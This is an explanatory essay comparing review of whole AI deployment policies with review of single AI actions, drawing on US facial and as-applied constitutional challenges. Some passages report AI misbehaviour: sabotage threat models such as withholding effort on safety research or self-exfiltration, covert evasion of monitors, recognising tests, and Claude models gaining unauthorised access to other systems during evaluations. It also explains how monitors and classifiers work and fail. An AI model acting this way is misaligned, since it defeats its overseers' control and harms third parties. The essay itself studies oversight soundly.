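# Judging AI deployment policies as a whole or judging individual AI actions

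## What is a deployment policy, and what is an action?

People assessing an AI system can judge either the arrangement under which an organisation uses it (which model, for whom, with what tools and limits, under whose supervision) or something the system did, such as one answer it gave or one payment it made. The two judgments can differ, because a well-designed arrangement will still produce some bad decisions if it runs long enough, and a badly designed one can go for months without a decision that anybody would complain about. American constitutional lawyers have argued over a very similar choice for decades, because a court that doubts a law has to decide whether to judge the law as a whole or only what officials did with it in the case at hand.

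Suppose a government benefits agency lets an AI agent decide 1,000,000 claims a year. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task in several steps and uses tools, such as a database search.) The agent reads each claim, looks up the claimant's records and grants or refuses the benefit. It cannot make an award above a fixed sum or stop a payment that is already running, so it passes those cases to a caseworker. A monitor, meaning an automated check that reads what the agent does, flags some decisions and blocks others before they take effect. Claimants can appeal a refusal to a human official.

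The agency is invented, but its size matters. If the agent is wrong on 1% of claims, it makes 10,000 wrong decisions a year before the monitor or an appeal catches any. If a person needed ten minutes to check each decision, checking them all would take about 167,000 hours, roughly a year's work for a hundred people.

### The deployment policy

A deployment policy is an organisation's standing arrangement for using an AI system: which model it uses, for whom, and with which tools, limits, safeguards and monitoring. The agency's policy covers the choice of model, the ceiling on awards, the monitor and the appeal.

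A deployment policy covers much more than the model. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or classification, and a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. The "deployment environment" is the use case together with its technical and institutional context. A deployment policy sets whichever parts of the model, system and environment somebody can choose. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that testing a model on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) gives only a narrow view of such a system, since failures also come from the data pipeline, the way the parts fit together and how people respond to the output. For example, if the agency's caseworkers approve without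 checking whatever the agent refers to them, no test of the model will reveal it.

An example from medicine shows how much the arrangement can matter. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agent systems on 750 clinical audit cases. In a typical case, the agent read a patient's record, answered a question such as whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated how confident it was. An "oversight policy" then determined which answers to accept automatically and which to send to a clinician. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. But to reach 76% reliability with clinicians' help, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, about a third more than the 29.6% Sonnet 5 needed. The arrangement has to pick out the agent's wrong answers and get them to a human, so knowing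 that an agent is right on 80% of cases isn't enough to tell whether it is ready for use. The study covers one kind of work and one kind of oversight, so the size of the gap may not carry over to benefits claims.

A deployment policy is standing, but it can change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a synthesis by an international group of researchers, gives deployers the job of deciding how much autonomy an agent gets, setting the conditions for widening or narrowing it, and continuing to reassess after launch. The agency might start the agent on simple renewals and let it decide new claims only after six months of good results. That schedule would also be part of the policy.

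### Other things called "policy", and safety frameworks

In machine learning, "policy" instead means a mapping from situations to actions. It determines what the system does next given what it has seen so far, or the probability of each action it could take. In this sense the trained model more or less *is* the policy. People write deployment policies that others can read, but a model's mapping is encoded in millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can simply read it off them. The same model can also run under many deployment policies. The model that decides benefit claims for the agency may also draft emails for a bank, with the same mapping but quite different limits.

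The oversight policy that Chatrath and colleagues tested is a rule for when a human steps in, so it is one component of a deployment policy. They write it as π, which is confusing because machine-learning researchers normally use that letter for the model's mapping.

A safety framework is a developer's published document saying how it assesses risk and decides on development and release. Such frameworks typically consist of if-then commitments, under which the developer takes certain precautions if a model reaches a certain threshold. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the state's 2025 legislation on the most powerful models, describes a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. The legislation requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish one. The company that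 built the agency's model could follow its framework fully while the agency's deployment policy was still poor, because a wrongly refused housing benefit, though serious for the person concerned, is not the kind of catastrophe these frameworks address.

### Actions, transcripts and the levels between

An action is a single answer, decision or use of a tool by an AI system. Deciding one claim takes several actions, perhaps two record searches, a calculation, a refusal and a letter. A transcript is the record of the system's inputs, reasoning and actions in one task.

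*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript of an attempt at a task from its outcome, meaning the state of the world after the attempt. An AI travel agent can end its transcript by announcing that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Similarly, the agency could send a letter announcing an award that nobody ever pays. So even a verdict about one claim may need evidence from outside the transcript.

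Agents vary from run to run, so the same claim might get a different answer on a second try. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, which will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). A single correct decision is therefore weak evidence about the mapping that produced it.

There are several levels between the single action and the whole policy, and engineers already build for some of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes, among its example practices, stop controls that work on a task, on a session or on the entire system. For the benefits agency, the levels and a question at each might look like this:

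| Level | What it takes in | A question about the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Action | One decision or one use of a tool | Did the agent have good grounds to refuse this claim? |
| Transcript | The record of one claim from start to finish | Did the agent look up the claimant's earnings, or guess them? |
| Session | A stretch of work during which the agent keeps the same memory | Did a mistake on the first claim of the morning spill over into later ones? |
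| User | Everything the system does for one person | Did this claimant get consistent treatment across three claims? |
| Class of uses | All uses of one kind | Is the agent accurate enough on disability claims to decide them alone? |
| Deployment policy | The whole standing arrangement | Should the agency decide a million claims a year in this way? |

The levels don't nest neatly, since one person's three claims may fall into three different classes. The two ends are whole-policy review, which gives a verdict on the deployment policy, and single-action review, which gives a verdict on one action or one transcript. A verdict on a class of uses is closer to whole-policy review, because the agency can act on it by changing a rule, for instance by taking disability claims away from the agent.

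### Facial and as-applied challenges

A facial challenge is a claim that a law is invalid as a whole, whoever the government applies it to. If the challenge succeeds, the court strikes down the law, or the invalid part of it, for everyone.

An as-applied challenge is a claim that a law is invalid when applied to a particular person or situation. If the challenge succeeds, the law no longer applies to that person or situation but stays in force elsewhere.

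"Facial" comes from "on its face", meaning as written. *Constitutional Law* (Idleman, 2023), a handout for law students, explains the difference between facial and as-applied challenges with an example from Los Angeles International Airport. In 1983 the airport's commissioners closed its central terminal to "First Amendment activities" by anyone. The First Amendment is the part of the US Constitution that protects free speech, and the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the rule without needing to know what any particular visitor wanted to say. If the commissioners had instead written a sensible ban on disorderly conduct, and airport officials had used it against protected speech, the speaker would probably have brought only an as-applied challenge. If the speaker had won, the ban would still have applied to people who really were disorderly.

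The legal debate is useful for AI because lawyers have to say which kind of challenge they are bringing, and judges have to give reasons for how they treat it. People who assess AI systems face the same choice and can easily make it without noticing, as when someone argues for withdrawing a product because of one alarming transcript. The analogy is limited because a court hearing such a challenge decides whether a law is constitutional, while the agency also has to consider error rates and cost, and can rewrite its own policy quickly. The legal tests generally make a facial challenge the harder kind to win and may not suit AI at all, but the distinctions behind them carry over better.

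A defect in the law itself can be mundane. The U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015) concerned an ordinance that required hotel operators to keep guest records and show them to any police officer on demand. An operator who refused risked six months in jail. The Court described a facial challenge as "an attack on a statute itself as opposed to a particular application", and it struck down the inspection clause because operators had no opportunity to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced a penalty for refusing it. The clause would have had this defect even if every officer had behaved well. The benefits agency would create the same sort of defect if it abolished the appeal, even if each of the million decisions were correct.

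### Evidence, verdict and remedy

People arguing about whether to judge policies or actions often conflate three questions: what evidence the reviewer examines, what the verdict is about, and what changes as a result.

Each answer was different in the hotel case. The evidence was mainly the text of the ordinance, along with an agreed statement that police had inspected the motels' records without consent or a warrant. The verdict was about the inspection clause as written. Although the court struck down that clause, operators still had to keep the records, and police could still see them with the operator's consent or a proper warrant.

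In the clinical audits, Chatrath and colleagues score each case 1 if the agent and its human overseers together complete it successfully and 0 if they don't. The reliability of an oversight policy π, written R(π), is the expected score over the whole population of cases. They look for the cheapest policy whose reliability reaches the target, then fix that policy and test it on cases they held back. They use these scores for individual cases to judge the policy as a whole. Single actions can therefore be evidence about a policy, and a reviewer who reads transcripts all day may be judging the policy rather than each action.

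Suppose a student appeals against the agency's refusal, and the official who reads the transcript finds that the agent counted a study grant as income although the regulations exclude it. The official can simply reverse the refusal, in which case the evidence, verdict and remedy all concern one claim. Or the official can check 500 other student claims and find the same mistake in 60 of them. The verdict then concerns a class of uses, and the remedy might be a rule that sends student claims to caseworkers. Even if the agency decides that its policy is acceptable overall, it could still owe this student the money. It is harder to say how much the first transcript could have shown without the other 500.

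Moving from one level to another should not by itself change the standard. In *Bucklew v. Precythe* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2019), a prisoner argued that lethal injection would cause him terrible suffering because of his unusual medical condition. The existing test required prisoners to identify a workable alternative method that would significantly reduce the risk of severe pain, and he argued that it should apply only to facial challenges, not to as-applied challenges like his. The Court disagreed. Whether a challenge is facial or as-applied affects how much the challenger must show and the "breadth of the remedy", but the rule for what counts as a violation stays the same. The parallel with AI deployment is imperfect, because some standards for a deployment, such as whether an appeal exists, have no single-action version, but it fits the student's case well. If counting a study grant as income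 is an error at the appeal desk, it is still an error when the agency adds up its refusals at the end of the year, though the agency will want to see more than one such error before it changes the rule for every student.

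## How are AI deployments and single AI actions judged today?

AI developers built most of today's review of whole deployment policies themselves. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, other companies wrote their own, and legislators then borrowed from them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act among the laws that build on such frameworks. Review of single AI actions is more scattered, ranging from an engineer marking a test answer wrong to a tribunal making an airline pay for what its chatbot told a customer.

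### A risk report, step by step

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, is a voluntary safety framework that deals only with catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic's (2026) web page, updated on December 2, still lists it as current. The policy commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover every model the public can use, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those already analysed. Because people use the same models for very different work, each report covers many deployment policies at once.

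The second one, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out on August 14, runs to 186 pages and describes the position on July 15.

It starts from threat models, which are specific ways AI might cause a catastrophe. The RSP names four: helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, helping well-resourced teams to develop new ones, sabotage by misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and research automation fast enough to threaten international security. (A misaligned system, roughly, acts on something its developers would object to if they fully understood it.) The August report splits sabotage into eight pathways, including a model holding back effort on safety research and a model copying itself out of the company to run on its own. Cyberattacks are not among the core threat models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi finds that odd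 but accepts that there is an argument for leaving them out because they are not catastrophic enough.

Anthropic next compares evidence about what each model can do with the thresholds in the RSP. These thresholds are hard to write, as the one for automated research shows. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress doubles its pace for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the pace, it would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year, rather than 18.

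No benchmark measures that directly, so the August report relies on indirect evidence. On a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%, while Mythos 5, previously the company's most capable model, scored 50.3%. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that Anthropic thinks AI has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, and that the company's clearest tests no longer register improvements.

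The report then describes the safeguards and how well they work. The main safeguards against weapons are classifiers, which are models that recognise and block dangerous content, and controls on who may use a model without classifiers. Anthropic also promises to follow the practices a report describes or to track and report its departures from them. The August report disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking classifiers for biology did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms.

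The rating comes after that, and its definition is a strange one for a verdict on a whole company. The report treats misalignment as a property of a specific computation that a model performs in a given context, and risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from all such computations once safeguards have done their work. On paper, the verdict on the whole is a sum over units even smaller than an action. Since nobody can add those up one at a time, the report sorts them into problems Anthropic already knows about, unknown problems that would appear across most situations ("pervasive"), and unknown problems that would appear only in particular ones ("context-dependent"):

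R = R(known) + R(pervasive) + R(context-dependent)

Each of the three terms is then a product:

R(i) = P(i) × H(i) × U(i)

P is the probability that this kind of misalignment occurs, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the fraction of that harm the safeguards fail to prevent. As thezvi points out, these are accounting identities, true by definition, and they help only if somebody can measure the factors. Anthropic mostly estimates them in words. For example, it considers unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Those two phrases can't be multiplied to get a rating, so people have to choose the rating themselves. Senior staff argued for and against the change before the company raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents.

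Anthropic's specialists draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, normally receive the report after that. The company needs their approval only if it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models make some of the risk unavoidable.

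No rating triggers a fixed consequence, although the report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The first RSP was stricter. GovAI recounts that Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The current version promises delay in narrower circumstances, for instance when Anthropic has a model past the automated-research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers stop, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plan to release Model 2 and was not slowing development broadly. It is hard to know whether the risk assessment contributed much to the decision not to release that model, since Anthropic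 may simply have specialised it for internal work.

The last step is outside review. It is required only if the report covers a model that Anthropic itself concludes has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers can't meaningfully assess the conclusions. The Trust can also request a review, but it hadn't done so for the August report when the report came out.

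METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, has reviewed parts of both risk reports anyway, with varying access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the first report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion. Much of the case rested on a survey of 16 staff, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) then reviewed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version, and the company could veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions.

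A third review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out two weeks later on much better terms. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data, and METR could tell readers whether the company had redacted anything. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Such disagreements matter because Anthropic's own findings on thresholds partly determine when outside review becomes compulsory.

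The August report also includes a review of its misalignment section by a Claude model, which had access to Anthropic's internal messages, documents and code. The model took 24 minutes, began by noting its conflict of interest and described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair and wrote that two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail, given more time.

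### How OpenAI's framework differs

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework focuses more on each model's capability levels than on periodic reports about everything the company runs. It tracks capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in one of these areas if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which the framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches "Critical" if it could create unprecedented new routes to such harm. High models need sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys them, and Critical models also need them during development.

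OpenAI's staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's executives make the final decision, as Anthropic's do, and a board committee oversees the process. The two companies differ most clearly on hacking. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that is very good at hacking crosses a threshold and needs specific safeguards before release, whereas Anthropic has to handle hacking mostly outside its core threat models.

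Companies are hard to compare because their frameworks differ so much. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tried to apply one assessment to several of them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which examined AI agents working inside the companies and the risk of a "rogue deployment", roughly one that runs outside its developer's control.

### Safety cases

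A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore platforms wrote safety cases long before AI developers did. The author states a top-level claim, breaks it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and gives evidence for each.

The benefits agency might claim that a wrong refusal by its agent will never make a claimant lose their home. It could support this with three smaller claims: every refusal letter explains how to appeal, an official decides each housing appeal within ten days, and no landlord can evict a tenant in less than a month. If appeals start to take six weeks, the argument fails even if the agent is as accurate as ever, and a list of test scores wouldn't show the problem.

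A risk report can find any level of risk, whereas a safety case fails unless it reaches a particular conclusion. In practice the two overlap. Earlier versions of Anthropic's RSP required an "affirmative case" on misalignment once a model crossed a certain research threshold. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was practice for meeting such requirements, and it concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. The current RSP describes the sort of argument a developer should be able to make, in place of fixed lists of controls for future models, which Anthropic found "overly rigid".

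The misalignment section of the August report is much like a safety case and makes eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they probably can't misbehave while hiding it from the people and systems that watch them. Anthropic concedes that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Thezvi thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but is sceptical of the evidence, most of which comes from tests, because a model with such capabilities might recognise a test.

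### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how a provider can meet these duties, which apply whether or not the provider signs the code. A signatory writes a framework and, before releasing a model, gives the EU's AI Office a model report describing the risks and safeguards. The provider has to decide for itself whether the risks are acceptable, and must not go ahead if they aren't.

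The code also applies to single events. A provider that learns its model may have been involved in a serious incident has to send a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. According to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and the European Commission has been able to impose them on these providers since August 2, 2026.

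Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and large ones must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The short list of such incidents includes theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode it) and loss of control over a model, but only if they lead to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is harmed, as long as it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic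 risk.

The RSP uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, not as any statute defines it, so Anthropic handles the legal requirements in separate documents. When it released Mythos 5, Anthropic tested the model under both the RSP and a "Frontier Compliance Framework".

### How people and models grade transcripts

Single-action review usually starts before release, with tests. Suppose the benefits agency runs its agent on 500 old claims whose correct answers it already knows. A short program can check whether each award is correct to the penny. It's harder for a program to check whether a refusal letter explains the decision clearly, so the engineers give the transcript to a second model with a written rubric, a list of what counts as a pass. One line might be: "Did the agent look up the claimant's earnings before calculating the award? Answer yes or no, and quote the step." People settle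 the unclear cases and grade a sample themselves to see whether they can trust the model grader.

Checking a model grader against human grades is easy to get wrong. Suppose people grade 50 transcripts, find 5 bad ones, and agree with the model grader on 45 of the 50. That is 90% agreement, but a grader that passed every transcript would also score 90%. The engineers need to know how many of the 5 bad transcripts the grader caught. Even if the grader is reliable, a good grade only describes what the agent did in the test, and an agent may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

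Developers also use one model to probe another. The pilot report by Anthropic (2025) included an automated auditor of this kind, with a prompt containing a judge model's instructions for grading the results.

Model graders are most useful when there are far too many transcripts for people to read. After Anthropic discovered the gap in its biology classifiers, it had 133 million exchanges to check. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 over everything the contractors had typed, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, 92 in all. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. For the exchanges that were not flagged, this finding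 depends on the model having flagged the right transcripts.

In ordinary testing, a bad grade has modest consequences. It lowers a score, and the engineers may change the prompt or retrain the model. The score then often goes into a system card or risk report as evidence about the deployment as a whole.

### Monitors on live use

Once a system is in use, monitors do much of the judging, and some act before anything reaches the user. On its page of RSP updates, Anthropic (2026) describes a design from October 2024 in which one classifier checks the user's request and another checks the reply as the model produces it, updating a score with each fragment of text. If the score passes a set limit, the system can stop the reply midway. A lower limit catches more dangerous replies but also cuts off more harmless ones.

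A second kind of monitor reads transcripts afterwards, when there is time for a more careful look. In the 2024 design, a small, cheap model scans everything and passes anything suspicious to a stronger model, and people review the hard cases. If a new way around the safeguards appears, engineers patch it or adjust the model's instructions, then retrain the classifiers on examples of it.

Anthropic applies similar checks to its own use of its models, where it worries more about what an agent might do on its own initiative than about what a user might ask for. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the report, describes a second stage that filters out false alarms and sends about 50 trajectories (in effect, transcripts) a week to human reviewers. Other checks block actions before they take effect, including review of code before it joins the company's main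 codebase and "sandboxing" (running an agent in a closed environment).

The judge here is usually a model. It applies whatever standard its developers wrote into its prompt or training examples, and a person sees only what the earlier stages pass on. The classifier gap shows how much this review depends on the monitor running. The setting that turned off blocking on the contractor platforms also turned off logging, so the flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms" and left no alarms to follow up later.

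### Incident reports, appeals and lawsuits

An incident report explains what a system did in one event that went wrong, why nothing stopped it, who was harmed and what the organisation will change. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The company found them by rereading old transcripts after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress complained in a letter that the earliest case had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) then set out changes, including wider monitoring of transcripts after the fact.

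Here the developer investigates itself and chooses most of the standard and the remedy, unless a law such as SB 53 applies. Public databases provide a weaker check from outside. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports about AI and labels events as incidents or hazards. The monitor has an entry for the August risk report, titled *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), so a list of events can include a review of a whole policy.

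The person affected by a decision starts the appeal. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, limits when a machine alone can make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. When it allows such a decision under a contract or with the person's consent, the person has the right to have a human step in and to contest the outcome. At the benefits agency, the official applies the same regulations the agent should have applied, and the process doesn't require anyone to look for other claimants with the same problem.

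A lawsuit over one output can go further into how an organisation runs its system. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares just after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly told him he could apply for the discount after his trip. The airline refused to pay and argued, among other things, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. Evidence about how the airline ran the chatbot could have mattered under that standard, because it concerns the airline's conduct, but the tribunal ruled on a single misleading answer. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, and did not require the airline to change or withdraw the chatbot.

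Much larger legal claims are coming. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI companies now face lawsuits over loss of control of their systems.

### The two levels side by side

| Form of review | Object | Evidence | Timing | Judge | Consequence of a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole policy** | | | | | |
| Risk report | A developer's models and safeguards together | Tests, staff surveys, monitoring results, past incidents | Every three to six months at Anthropic | The developer's executives; sometimes outside reviewers comment | A higher rating, new safeguards or a delay, mostly at the developer's discretion |
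| Safety case | One system in a stated setting | An argument with evidence for each claim | Usually before use, and again when the setting changes | Whoever must accept the argument | The operator has to fix the gap or hold back the system |
| Legal duties on frameworks | The framework, and whether the developer follows it | Published documents and reports to officials | At release and at intervals afterwards | EU or Californian authorities | Fines |
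| **Single action** | | | | | |
| Graded test | One transcript | The transcript, a rubric and the final outcome | Mostly before release | A program, a model or a person | A lower score, sometimes retraining |
| Live monitor | One request, reply or transcript | The text and tool use, as they happen or from logs | Within seconds, or later | A model first, people for a few cases | A blocked action or an investigation |
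| Incident report | One event | Logs and transcripts | After harm or a near miss | Usually the developer; authorities for some events | Changes to safeguards, fines for failing to report |
| Appeal | One decision about a person | The case file and the rules for that decision | After the person complains | A human official | A reversed decision |
| Lawsuit | Harm from one output or event | Whatever the parties can obtain and prove | Often years later | A court or tribunal | Compensation, sometimes an order to change a practice |

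## When do courts judge a whole law, and when only one application?

American judges have rules for when to judge a whole law and when to judge only one application, while most people who review AI systems have no rule for choosing between the whole policy and the single action. The judges' rules strongly favor judging the single application. Someone who wants a court to strike down a whole law usually has to show that it is invalid in every application, or close to it. The main exception is for laws that restrict speech.

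### *Salerno*: no set of circumstances

The strictest test for striking down a whole law comes from a Mafia prosecution. The Bail Reform Act of 1984 let federal judges jail people before trial if the government proved, at a hearing where both sides could present evidence, that no conditions of release would keep the community reasonably safe. In 1986 the government used it against Anthony Salerno and Vincent Cafaro, whom it described as the boss and a captain of the Genovese crime family. An appeals court struck down this part of the Act on its face, reasoning that the government may not jail people simply to prevent crimes they might commit later.

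The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). It held that someone bringing a facial challenge must show that "no set of circumstances exists under which the Act would be valid". Showing that the law might work unconstitutionally in some conceivable case isn't enough. The Court found the Act's safeguards, which included a right to ask for a lawyer, written findings and a quick appeal, adequate for detaining at least some people, and this was enough to defeat the facial challenge.

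Salerno and Cafaro had not argued that the Act was unconstitutional on the facts of their own case, and the Court did not decide how long a detention could last before it became punishment. So a prisoner held for years without trial could still have brought an as-applied challenge.

Read literally, the test lets one valid application save a law with thousands of invalid ones. But some defects affect every application. The missing review in the Los Angeles hotel ordinance, for example, affected every demand for records, so there was no need to count valid and invalid inspections. The Court has also recognised a slightly softer version of the test, under which a challenger can win by showing that a law lacks a "plainly legitimate sweep", meaning a range of clearly valid uses. And the justices don't always follow *Salerno*, as the legal scholar Richard Fallon found when he counted their cases.

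### *Broadrick* and the fear of silence

The Court applies a more generous rule, called overbreadth, in free speech cases. The leading case came from Oklahoma, which barred its civil servants from raising political money or taking part in campaigns. Those who broke the rule faced dismissal and possibly criminal penalties. The state said that three employees of its Corporation Commission had worked on their boss's 1970 re-election campaign and asked colleagues to help, and that two of them had asked for money.

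The three conceded that Oklahoma could forbid what they had done. They objected to the law's effect on other people, because the state's personnel board read it as also banning political buttons and bumper stickers.

Normally that argument would have failed. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Broadrick v. Oklahoma* (1973) that a person to whom a law validly applies can't challenge it because it might be invalid when applied to somebody else. Judges settle disputes between the people in front of them and are not "roving commissions" that review the nation's laws.

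Courts make an exception for speech because a broad law can deter it without ever being enforced. A clerk who fears losing her job over a bumper sticker will probably peel it off. The state then has nothing to charge her with, so no judge sees the invalid application. Because this "chilling effect" makes waiting for as-applied challenges a poor way to find the problem, courts sometimes let a person whose own conduct is unprotected argue on behalf of the people who kept quiet.

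The three employees still lost, five votes to four. In *Broadrick* the Court called the deterrent effect of a broad law "at best a prediction", and thought that at some point a prediction can't justify stopping a state from punishing conduct it may plainly punish. The overbreadth must be "substantial" compared with the law's plainly legitimate sweep, particularly if the law regulates conduct as well as speech. Courts could deal with any remaining unconstitutional applications one at a time. The clerk with the bumper sticker would have to risk punishment to display it, even though the exception was meant to spare her that risk.

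The First Amendment Encyclopedia quotes the Court as calling overbreadth "strong medicine", to be used only as a last resort and not when judges can fix the problem by reading the law more narrowly. The Los Angeles airport rule against "First Amendment activities" was broad enough to justify using it. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, points out that the rule would technically have prohibited speaking, writing and wearing campaign buttons. Buttons were a marginal case under the Oklahoma law, which mainly covered fundraising and campaigning by officials, whereas the airport rule was aimed entirely at protected speech.

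### *Washington State Grange* and the unprinted ballot

The Court's fullest explanation of why it dislikes facial challenges came in an election case. In 2004 nearly 60% of voters in Washington State approved a new kind of primary. The ballot would list each candidate with a "party preference" the candidate had chosen, people could vote for anyone, and the top two would advance to the general election even if they named the same party. A party could not stop a candidate it disliked from naming it. The parties sued as soon as the state issued its regulations, arguing that voters would mistake candidates who named a party for its official nominees.

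They lost 7–2 in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Washington State Grange v. Washington State Republican Party* (2008). One reason was that facial challenges often rest on speculation. The state hadn't yet printed a ballot, so nobody could know whether voters would find it confusing. Another was that courts should not decide a constitutional question before they have to, or set a broader rule than the facts require. The Court also wanted to respect the lawmakers, in this case the voters themselves, because a facial ruling can "short circuit the democratic process" by blocking a law that officials might have carried out lawfully.

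The justices then themselves speculated about how the state could avoid widespread confusion. They suggested that the ballot could carry a prominent disclaimer or use a phrase such as "my party preference is the Republican Party". Because the state could implement the law in such a way, the facial challenge failed.

Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result but thought that much would depend on the actual ballot. A clear ballot would probably be constitutional, while one that merely printed party names beside the candidates' names would not be. He also suspected that the state had little interest in designing a clear one. Justice Scalia, dissenting, saw no need to wait for the actual ballot, because the state was attaching a party's name to a candidate on an official ballot and giving the party no space to disown the candidate.

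Both sides were guessing about ballots that didn't yet exist, and the Court resolved the uncertainty against the challengers. That approach is easiest to defend when a mistake can be corrected later with little harm. If the first ballots had been misleading, the parties could have sued again with much better evidence, but only after an election that nobody was likely to rerun.

### *Ayotte* and cutting out the bad part

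A court that finds some applications of a law invalid must still decide whether the rest of the law can remain in force. This question is called severability. A judge can sometimes strike out an invalid clause, and in other cases can leave the text unchanged but forbid officials to apply it in certain situations.

In 2003 New Hampshire passed a law that made doctors wait 48 hours after notifying a parent before performing an abortion on a minor. The law had an exception for saving the minor's life but none for other medical emergencies. In a very small percentage of cases, a delay could cause serious and often irreversible harm to the minor's health. The state conceded that, under the precedents of the time, it would be unconstitutional to apply the law in a way that created significant health risks. The lower courts blocked the whole law.

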